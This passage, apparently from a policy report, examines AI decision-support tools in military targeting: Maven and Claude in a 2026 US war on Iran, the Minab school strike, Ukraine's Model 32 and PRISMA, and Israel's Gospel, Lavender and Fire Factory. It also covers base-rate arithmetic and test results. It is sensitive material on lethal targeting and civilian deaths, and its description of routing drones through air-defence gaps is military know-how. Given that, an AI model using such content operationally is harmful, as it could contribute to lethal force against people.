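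Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper said in an official statement that American forces used AI and that humans made the final decisions. He named no tools, so the evidence for Maven's role comes from other officials. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when the news agency AFP asked how Maven was performing. But Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, predicted in an interview broadcast by Democracy Now! that people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation driven by AI.

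The claims about Claude come from press reports, most of which cite unnamed people, and the reports disagree. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats the claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* attributes more than 1,000 "strike options" to Maven as a whole. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

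These figures look suspiciously close to the number of targets that US forces struck. If the software suggested 1,000 targets and officers struck the same 1,000, they rejected none of its suggestions. A strike option is also a way of attacking a target, and one target can have several. Most likely, someone in the chain of reporting mistook a count of strikes for a count of suggestions. Claude probably helped staff sort and rank targets, but there is little evidence that it picked a thousand of them.

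Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first day's strikes. O'Connor credits Maven with helping in that day's attacks as a whole. Killing a head of state is a political decision, and it was a deliberate escalation whatever software the planners used. Maven's influence on escalation is easier to see in the pace of the campaign. Anonymous sources quoted by Axios said that by July Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The war continued. A commander who runs out of targets can stop, hit the same places again or look for new kinds of target, and looking for new kinds is the most likely to escalate the war.

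Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a related criticism to O'Connor. He said that the systems produce as many possible targets as they can, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This is a criticism of strategy, and it could be true even if the software worked perfectly.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab heard that fighting had started and began calling parents to collect their children. Parents later said they had half an hour at most. At about 11.20 a missile hit the building. The principal and a teacher moved some surviving pupils into the prayer room, where a second missile struck, according to witnesses cited by Airwars (2026). Munitions specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk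 cruise missile. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead have varied, mostly because early totals were too high.

| Who counted | When | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Early March 2026 | 168 | Not separated |
| Prosecutor of Minab county | 9 April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
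| Airwars | October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars' figure is the best documented, because its researchers identified all 157 by name. They keep 168 as an upper limit. The prosecutor's total came after DNA tests on remains that families could not recognise, and it includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old foetus. A medical spokesman said that about 40 per cent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable, so some were quite likely counted twice in the early days. Some reports, including one from CNN that Egypt Independent carried, cite state media for 168 children and 14 adults. This is probably an error, since the prosecutor gave 168 as the earlier total for children and adults together. American reports from March and April often say 165 or 175. Most also call it a girls' school, but boys had classrooms on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls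 among the dead.

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times, found from satellite images that the building was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the war, the school had its own website, and its playground markings were visible from space. The American record still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. According to the New York Times' report on the preliminary inquiry, officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China, and Iran's navy had not been a high priority.

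The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the database that targeting staff used because the two systems did not communicate. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform later showed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which staff ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. These accounts all come from unnamed people, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newspaper, but they agree on the main point that the military hit the building it meant to hit and was wrong about what the building was.

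Whether AI contributed is more contested. The claim that it did rests mainly on a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on a target list that took hours in earlier wars now took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had by then sharply cut the office that Congress created for this purpose, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

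The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike, although some headlines suggest it has. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes a review that reportedly named outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside the reliance on Maven.

In March, Albergotti argued against blaming AI for the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff choose in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to this account, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Image-comparison software can spot a new wall or entrance and might have prevented the strike, but only if a reviewer had asked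 for the comparison.

Crootof (2026) argues similarly in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, comparing Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In October, retired general David Petraeus also said that a person had made the final decision at Minab. That was his own assessment, and Bloomberg had never reported otherwise.

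Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than Albergotti's on what happened inside the system, because its sources had worked on the review, while most of Albergotti's were describing how the process normally runs. Bloomberg's account also gives some direct support to RUSI's earlier inference that AI tools were involved. But its sources are anonymous, and officers under investigation, or their friends, might want to shift some of the blame onto software.

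The accounts conflict less than their headlines do, since in both, people left a false record in a database for about ten years. If Bloomberg is right, Maven then carried that record into the first day's list, and the work moved so fast that people had little time to question it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes much the same sequence.

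The main disagreement is over whether slower planning would have saved the school. An analyst with a free hour could have found its website, and Reuters found it in a list of local businesses. But ten years of slower work had not corrected the record, and reviewers may have had a day or two with this target and still missed the error. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which only copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". His view seems the most reasonable reading of Minab so far, since the software did not create the mistake but probably made it harder to catch.

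CNN's report complicates the idea that staff simply trusted the machine. If the alerts appeared as its sources say, staff accepted a computer's recommendation but dismissed a computer's warning about the same site. Haste would explain both decisions, while automation bias would explain only the first. It is unclear whether Maven or a separate tool showed the alerts.

The Pentagon has released very little. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, according to a reconstruction The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July. President Trump nonetheless blamed Iran. Cooper came closest to an official admission on 19 May, telling a House committee that, of 39 reported incidents of civilian harm, only Minab "correlated with a US strike". In the same answer, Cooper called the site "an active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary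 Guard Corps] base". When asked what the preliminary inquiry had found, Cooper said only that it had led to a fuller investigation, which was nearly finished.

According to the CNN report in Egypt Independent, investigators had already sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the report arrived (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release the report. It was still unpublished on 26 November,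 according to O'Connor. The UN mission had meanwhile concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

An error like the one in Minab can cause accidental escalation. This one happened hours into a war that the United States and Israel had started deliberately, so its effect on Iran's retaliation is hard to isolate. The same error would have been far more dangerous during a crisis, before either side had decided to fight.

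### Proposed, rejected and planned beforehand

The Pentagon has not published any of the three numbers that would show how much the software shaped the campaign. The first is how many targets AI proposed, for which the only public figures are doubtful press reports of about 1,000 on the first day.

The number of proposals that officers rejected is also missing. To use invented figures, if officers approved 1,000 of 5,000 sites proposed by Maven, they rejected 80%, which would suggest serious review. If they approved 1,000 of 1,050, they rejected fewer than 5%. The reasons for rejection would also matter, because an officer can drop a target for lack of a free aircraft without checking whether it is a school.

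The number of targets that staff had planned before the war is also unknown. Albergotti's sources describe a list built over decades. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that officials had been developing Iranian targets for several years and reportedly added hundreds of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. If nine in ten of the first day's targets came from such lists, Maven's main contribution that day was to match weapons to places that people had already chosen. Maven may have played a larger part in choosing targets in the following weeks, as staff worked through the old lists and had to find mobile launchers and other targets that no one could have listed years in advance. Central Command's total of 13,000 combines both kinds of target.

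## Strike planning in Ukraine, Russia and Gaza

Maven is used both to find targets and to plan attacks on them. Ukraine and Israel have built separate tools for parts of this work, and Ukrainian officers believe Russia now has some too. The main difference between the tools is whether a person chooses the target before the software starts.

### Model 32

Ukraine's Model 32 is an artillery tool that works out how to carry out a fire mission a unit already has. Ukraine and NATO showed it in Vilnius alongside Model 13. According to the Defence Ministry's description, reported by InternetUA, the model takes in the unit's task, weapons, ammunition, available firing positions and any operational limits. It generates possible ways to carry out the mission and uses data on logistics, ballistics and impact zones to remove those that cannot work. It then scores the remaining options and ranks them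 for an officer.

Suppose a brigade wants to hit a Russian ammunition store within 20 minutes and has four ways to do it. (All the figures are invented.)

| Option | Ready to fire in | Ammunition | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer A, where it stands | 6 minutes | Needs 10 shells, has 14 | Feasible |
| Howitzer B, after moving | 15 minutes | Needs 10 shells, has 60 | Feasible |
| Mortar | 3 minutes | Enough | Removed: the store is 9 km away and the mortar reaches 7 km |
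| Rocket launcher | 5 minutes | Enough | Removed: rockets could land on a Ukrainian trench near the store |

Ballistics rules out the mortar, and the impact zone rules out the rockets. If howitzer A had only eight shells, logistics would have ruled it out as well.

That leaves two options to rank. Say the software gives howitzer A 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for the ammunition it would have left, and gives howitzer B 4 for speed and 9 for ammunition. A wins by 7.2 to 5.5 if speed counts for 70 per cent of the total, but B wins by 7.5 to 4.8 if ammunition does. The order depends on weights that someone set before the officer saw the list. The ministry has not said which factors Model 32 scores or who sets the weights.

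An officer who disagrees with the ranking can pick the second option, but mistakes in the filtering are harder to catch. If a stock record wrongly lists howitzer A as having only four shells, the software removes the fastest option, and the officer will not know it existed unless the software lists what it removed.

The ministry expects the model to shorten planning and reduce the need to compare options by hand, but does not say how much time it would save. Any gain should also be compared with what Ukrainian gunners' existing software already achieves. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from 2024, describes Kropyva, a program that a volunteer group developed in 2014 and 90 to 95 per cent of artillery units had adopted. A soldier enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet, and Kropyva sends them to the nearest available battery with the aiming data already worked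 out. CSIS says this routinely cuts the time from order to strike by a factor of up to ten, and classes Kropyva as modern software without AI. Model 32 would also compare batteries and weapons, which helps most when the nearest battery is not the best one.

The developers have given the Model 32 prototype to its Ukrainian users for trials, which puts it in the testing stage described earlier. If the trials go well, more combat units could get it. There is no evidence yet that anyone has fired a shell based on its output.

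### PRISMA and strikes deep inside Russia

Much of the planning for drone strikes a thousand kilometres or more inside Russia concerns the route. In May 2026 CNN showed Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, planning routes at a secret command post with software called PRISMA. According to Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, PRISMA uses records of earlier missions to analyse where Russia intercepted drones, which areas its radars cover, how active its air defences were and which routes previous waves took. It looks for gaps in the defences, calculates new routes through them, and helps operators change flight plans during a mission.

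The unit also launches hundreds of decoys. The Public's *The Ukrainian Armed Forces are deploying swarms of drones* (2026) reports that the unit's commander, callsign Vector, told CNN that some are empty and others carry a small charge. Decoys draw fire away from the armed drones, and each one that Russia shoots down presumably also adds an interception point to the records. The method's weakness is that these records go out of date, since Russia can close a recorded gap overnight by moving a gun crew.

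Nearly all the public detail on PRISMA comes from that one CNN report, for which HUR chose what to show. Several outlets have retold it, but their agreement adds no evidence. Khomenko and dev.ua's *GUR uses Palantir's PRISMA AI platform to plan massive drone strikes* go further than the film by attributing PRISMA to Palantir. The Insider is more careful, pointing out that nobody in the film says the name PRISMA, which appears only in the corner of maps in the background. It says the theory that PRISMA is a layer on top of Gotham, Palantir's platform for armies and intelligence agencies, came from a pro-war Russian Telegram channel.

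There is better evidence that Palantir has some part in planning these strikes. Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Fedorov also listed the integration of the company's technology into planning deep strikes inside Russia among the results of cooperation. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he did not say whether "planning" meant choosing refineries, plotting routes or merging satellite images. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI and Ukraine’s defence strategy*, an account of a meeting between Fedorov and Palantir's chief executive, makes the smaller claim that Ukrainian AI tools already help with mission planning and that the two sides may pursue joint development.

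It is hard to tell how much the software improves the strikes. Since March 2026 Ukraine has regularly reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front, according to The Insider. *Elite Ukrainian military unit uses drones to weaken Kremlin's war machine* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in June that Russia still intercepts most of the long-range drones, though some had reached an oil refinery outside Moscow in May. Ukraine was also launching far more of them. *Prolonged Russian air strikes against Ukraine* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, cites an analysis which found that in March Ukraine sent more drones against Russia than Russia sent against Ukraine, for the first time in the full-scale war. Russia said it shot down 7,347 that month. At that volume, more drones would get through even on mediocre routes. To isolate PRISMA's contribution, HUR would have to compare losses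 on PRISMA's routes with losses on routes that experienced officers drew for similar targets on the same nights.

Deep strikes also bring planning in this war closest to the danger that Posen described. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's early-warning system for nuclear missiles. No report connects that attack with planning software, but a program that treats every radar as just another obstacle could lead to a similar attack.

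### What Ukraine infers about Russia

Public claims that Russia plans strikes with AI come mainly from the Ukrainian officers who have to stop those strikes. In April 2026, a senior air-defence commander expressed concern to Reuters about Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could make each strike much faster to plan. Hunder reported the remark in June in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

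In October Yurii Cherevashenko, deputy commander of the Ukrainian air force, told a parliamentary commission of inquiry that he was sure Russia used AI to plan at least the routes of its attacks, but that the scale was hard to assess. Some attacks on Odesa had lasted a long time and come in waves with very short pauses, InternetUA reports, which Cherevashenko thought would have been extremely difficult without AI.

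This is one side's interpretation of the other side's behaviour. Neither officer described a captured program, an intercepted order or a prisoner's testimony. Reuters did not name the commander it spoke to in April, so both statements may come from Cherevashenko.

One simpler explanation for long attacks with short pauses is the number of drones. OSW's *37 hours of Russian air strikes* (2026) reports that in mid-April Russia launched nearly 1,000 drones and 50 missiles at Ukraine in 37 hours, including what a navy spokesman called a record number against Odesa in one night. A thousand drones in 37 hours is about one every two minutes across the country, so the pauses will be short however Russia plans the attack.

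Russia has also changed its equipment. The same spokesman, Dmytro Pletenchuk, said in August that Russia had periodically used jet-powered Shahed-238 drones and a loitering munition called Banderol in the Odesa region since about mid-July, according to BlackSeaNews' *Плетенчук: Росія змінила тактику дронових ударів по Одещині* (2026). Jet and propeller drones launched together arrive at different times, which prolongs an attack. Crews in occupied Crimea can also send waves in quick succession because their launch sites are close to Odesa across open water. After more than four years of war, Russian staff officers should be able to stagger launches with a timetable and ordinary scheduling software.

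Ukraine has much firmer evidence of AI on board Russian drones than of AI in Russian strike planning, because drones leave wreckage. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That module helps a single drone in flight. Examining it doesn't show how Russia planned the raid, because any planning software would be on a computer in Russia.

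Cherevashenko may still be right. PRISMA shows that software can do this kind of routing, and Russia has records of its own earlier attacks to feed into it. But an officer explaining to an inquiry why attacks on a city were so hard to stop has some reason to stress the enemy's technology. The warning to Reuters came just after a month in which Ukraine, according to OSW, intercepted almost 90 per cent of what Russia launched, its best rate in over a year. If AI was improving Russian plans that spring, the improvement did not appear in the national figures. Better evidence would be routes that shifted within minutes of Ukraine moving its guns, faster than staff could redraw them by hand.

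When asked how to counter Russia's AI, Cherevashenko said that Ukraine was also introducing AI, for example in automated gun turrets. An unconfirmed belief about an enemy's software can therefore affect what a country builds.

### Gospel, Lavender and Fire Factory

Israel's three best-known systems do different jobs, though news stories often merge them. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to attack, Lavender scores people, and Fire Factory schedules raids on targets that officers have already approved.

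The Israeli military acknowledged Gospel on its website in November 2023, saying that its targeting directorate used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace. It said that Gospel gives recommendations to an analyst, with the aim that they completely match the analyst's own identification. A complete match would not show that the software was right, because it could result from analysts always agreeing with it.

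Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the system generated 100 targets a day during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past. Forces attacked half of the 100, he said. The comparison exaggerates what the software added, because it sets days of war against mostly quiet years. But Kochavi also gave the share of targets attacked, which the Pentagon has not released for Maven. That share doesn't show whether officers rejected the other half or ran out of time and aircraft.

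Yuval Abraham (2023), in *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted current and former intelligence officers who said that Gospel let the military produce targets far faster than before. One said the emphasis was on quantity, not quality. Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post that Gospel quickly generated hundreds more targets when Israel had used up its prepared list in the first days of the war. If software keeps refilling the list, commanders are less likely to run short of targets, as the Americans reportedly did in Iran, and have to ask what further strikes would achieve.

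The evidence on Lavender is more contested. In *'Lavender'* (2024), Abraham reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The signs it used included being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address, which people who have fled their homes in a war also do.

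People set the cut-off score and, according to the officers, changed it. When commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil-defence workers. The officers also said that staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. After that check, they said, the military let staff treat the list much like an order, with a review that reportedly took seconds. Another tool, called Where's Daddy?, signalled when a man on the list had gone home, and the military often bombed him there with his family.

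The Israeli military rejected this account, telling the Guardian in April 2024 that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It said the officers had described a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own orders.

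The two versions are partly compatible. A database that ranks people by a score fits both descriptions, in which case the disagreement is about how officers used the ranking. The denial that any such AI exists is harder to accept. The Guardian found a recording of a February 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. The official said Israel had used it in the 2021 fighting, but stressed that people made the decisions. The recording supports the officers' account of how the tool worked. The evidence for how carelessly staff used it after 7 October is still the officers' testimony. The six officers spoke anonymously, but they were describing their own work, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves.

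Israel's Fire Factory resembles Model 32 but works on a much larger scale. Marissa Newman of Bloomberg described it in *Israel Quietly Embeds AI Systems in Deadly Military Operations* (2023). It uses data on approved targets to calculate how much ammunition each needs, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli military official said that people vet each target and raid plan. A colonel told Newman that work that once took hours now took minutes, plus a few more for human review. The article appeared three months before the Gaza war, so it is good evidence that Israel had the system but weak evidence of how Israel has used it since.

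### Planning against Iran

Israel prepared its June 2025 attack on Iran over many months, a different kind of work from finding hundreds of new targets in a week. The Associated Press article *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI to stun and hobble Iran* (2025) quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who helped select people and sites. The officer said that AI helped staff sift quickly through the data they had collected, an effort that began in October 2024. The officer's own task was to compile a list of Iranian generals, noting where they worked and spent their free time.

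In this account, people build the target list after AI searches the data. The account comes from one unnamed officer who spoke just after a successful opening attack, and it does not show whether software also scheduled the raids. Errors can occur even when there is time to plan. In an earlier investigation, from February 2025, the Associated Press reported that an Israeli translation program had confused the Arabic word for the grip of a rocket launcher with the word for a payment. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, but another officer who happened to be there noticed it. Otherwise, people talking about money might have ended up on a target list.

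Combining search and scheduling affects crisis stability. Israel opened the June war by killing senior commanders in their homes in a single night, which required planners to know where many people slept and to time many strikes to land together. As with India's software, this ability makes striking first look less risky, and it may make rivals more inclined to strike early.

### How the cases compare

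| Tool | What the software does | What people decide | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 32 | Removes fire plans that cannot work and ranks the rest | The mission, and which plan to use | Ministry announcement of a prototype |
| PRISMA | Finds gaps in air defences and plots drone routes | Targets and launches | One CNN visit that HUR arranged |
| Russian planning software | Possibly plots routes and times waves | Unknown | Ukrainian inference from the attacks |
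| Gospel | Proposes sites to attack | Whether to approve each site | The Israeli military's own statements, and insiders |
| Lavender | Scores people | The cut-off score, and whether to strike | Six anonymous officers, whom the military disputes |
| Fire Factory | Matches targets to ammunition and aircraft, and schedules raids | Targets beforehand, the raid plan afterwards | Israeli officers' briefing in 2023 |

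Governments have been most willing to confirm the least controversial tools. Ukraine announced a program that sorts artillery plans, and Israel briefed a reporter on one that schedules aircraft. The most serious claim, that software marked tens of thousands of people for possible attack, rests on the accounts of witnesses who took a risk by talking. The military's denial is a reason for caution about the details, but a government would probably deny this whether or not it was true.

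Errors in the two systems also harm different people. If PRISMA picks a bad route, Ukraine loses drones, and its operators find out the same night. If Lavender wrongly gives a shopkeeper a high score, the shopkeeper can be killed, and the military may never learn of the mistake. It might even record the shopkeeper as a confirmed militant and count the death as a success. Mistakes therefore tend to be easier to detect in tools that plan a strike on a chosen target than in tools that propose the target.

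Ukraine intends to extend such advice beyond routes and shells. Tsvok, who runs its military AI centre, told Hunder that the goal was a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions, but Tsvok expects that AI could eventually become faster than the people involved, who would then slow decisions down. A delay can make an artillery battery lose the chance to hit a target, but at strategic command it gives someone time to consider how Moscow would react, for example to a strike on a kind of target that Ukraine has never hit before.

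## How well the tools perform in tests

The armed forces that use these tools have published almost no error rates. Public forecasting contests and American military exercises provide some of the missing evidence. Simple arithmetic also limits how far anyone should trust a warning of a rare event.

### Why most warnings are false

A base rate is how often an event occurs overall, with or without warning signs. When the base rate is low, most warnings are false even if the model is good, because the model can raise false alarms in so many quiet places and weeks.

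Suppose an army divides its front into 10,000 map cells, and in the next few hours the enemy will attack 200 of them, or 2 per cent. A model flags 90 per cent of the cells that the enemy will attack, but also 10 per cent of the quiet ones. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Quiet | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

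Only 180 of the 1,160 warnings, about 16 per cent, are right. The model is still very useful, because a commander who sends interceptor crews only to the flagged cells covers 12 per cent of the front and meets 90 per cent of the attacks. Most false alarms send a crew to the wrong place for a few hours, but the 20 missed attacks could kill people.

A single accuracy figure would not show any of this. The model is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 cells, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. A program that always predicted "no attack" would be 98 per cent accurate but useless. India's 94 per cent figure has a similar weakness because it came without a false-alarm rate.

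Now suppose a government wants warning of a surprise attack by a rival, and the chance of one in any given week is 1 in 1,000. Its system detects 95 per cent of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, so it is better than the tactical model on both counts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a warning is right:

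P(attack | warning) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The result is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or about 2 per cent. Over 1,000 weeks, roughly 19 years, the government would get about 50 false warnings and probably one real one.

A 2 per cent chance of war this week is nearly 19 times the usual risk, so a warning justifies small, reversible steps such as checking other sources or recalling key staff. The warning becomes dangerous if leaders treat it as proof that an attack is coming. Someone who hears "95 per cent detection" may think an attack is 95 per cent likely, well above the 60 per cent at which striking first became the better option in the earlier example.

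The base rate of attacks is higher in a crisis. If analysts using ordinary intelligence already put the chance of an attack this week at 1 in 20, the same warning would be right half the time. But false alarms would probably become more common too, because an army preparing to defend itself moves troops and missiles much as an attacker does. If the false-alarm rate rose to 20 per cent, the chance that the warning was right would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

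A second system could help. In the peacetime example, if two independent systems both warned of an attack, the probability that one was coming would rise to about 27 per cent. But if both systems use the same satellite images, they may make the same mistake.

Better software could also reduce false alarms, but the improvement would be hard to prove. For a peacetime warning to have an even chance of being right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, or one false alarm in roughly 20 years. Developers would have to run the system for decades to confirm that rate from real warnings.

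### Forecasting contests

Researchers outside the armed forces have tested software on a related problem, forecasting deaths in war. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast deaths in conflicts that involve a state. VIEWS is an early-warning project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. The teams submitted their forecasts in June 2024 for the twelve months starting that July, so nobody could fit a model to known outcomes. They could forecast for whole countries, for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East, or both.

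Nobody dies in 99 per cent of those squares in a given month, so a forecast of no deaths is hard to beat. The contest therefore compares each model with simple rules. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places.

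Newer models do better. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) tested one on each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year. The model first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a square in a given month, then the likely number of deaths. The score measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual death toll, averaged over all the squares, so a perfect score is zero. Predicting no deaths everywhere would give a score equal to the average number of people killed per square.

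| Year | Mittermaier model | "No deaths anywhere" | Best rule based on past deaths | Model's lead over the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 4% |

The model beat the best simple rule every year, but its lead almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, when far more people died. The table slightly understates that lead, because for each year it compares the model with whichever simple rule turned out best. Mittermaier and colleagues also ran a simulation that suggested small gaps in the score can reflect real improvements, since nearly every square is empty and any sensible forecast does well there. In countries that saw violence, their model clearly beat the simple rules.

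The tool was better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the chance that nobody would be killed at more than 99 per cent, but a significant number of people were killed there. It also raised false alarms in quiet squares next to active fighting.

The software did less well in the live contest. PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, reported that in February 2025 one of the organisers' own baselines, Conflictology, led both rankings. Conflictology uses a place's monthly death tolls over the past year as the forecast for the next. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their model finished first among the teams' entries for the grid squares, but this doesn't show whether it overtook Conflictology.

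In 2026, general-purpose AI systems roughly matched professional forecasters on Metaculus, a platform where people and programs estimate the probability of world events whose outcomes will become public.

That result is a reason to take AI seriously as a second opinion, because professional forecasters set a high standard. However, neither the VIEWS nor the Metaculus results transfer directly to predicting the actions of an enemy who hides and adapts.

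VIEWS models depend heavily on where people have died before, and a surprise attack may come somewhere that has been quiet. Combatants also have far more reason to distort an enemy's forecasts than academic ones. A general who learned that the enemy's software treats fuel truck movements as a warning sign could move trucks back and forth for weeks, until the enemy stopped believing the warnings, and then attack.

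Metaculus forecasts only cover events that someone has thought to write a question about. Israeli officers had dismissed the possibility of a mass assault from Gaza, so they were unlikely to ask for its probability every week. Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters. A forecaster who gave the surprise attack in the earlier example a 0.1 per cent chance every week would match its long-run frequency exactly but never warn anyone before an attack.

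### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known test result for planning software comes from the US Army's XVIII (18th) Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history.

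The corps got this result in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers looked for possible targets, identified and located them, and ruled out any they could not lawfully attack. They then ranked the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired. The exercises began as basic simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Software companies updated Maven in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises.

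Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The study described how the Army built the system and deliberately left out operational details. It is therefore good evidence that far fewer people could do the work, but it doesn't show how often those people chose the wrong target.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the 2023–24 exercises and adds that Maven has improved dramatically since then.

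Comparing the two cells also overstates what AI contributed. The cell in Iraq was fighting an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps was shooting at practice targets. Communications, satellites and ordinary software had also improved over two decades. A fairer test would give a second team in the same exercise everything except the AI. The 20 soldiers also relied on at least 21 companies that helped develop the software. When bad weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and the developers improved it, but in a war that help might come too late.

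Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets rejected as well as targets chosen. Split equally among 20 people, that would leave each person 72 seconds per decision. A cell that small would also struggle if the software failed, a risk that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco raise about decision-support systems in general.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared software with people more directly in 2025, in three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and a team of military programmers built the software, and the Air Force compared its results with the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

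| | Task | People alone | With AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible against a target | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | On par with people |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people |
| DASH 3 | Build full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under a minute, 97% usable with the best tool | 3% unusable with the best tool |

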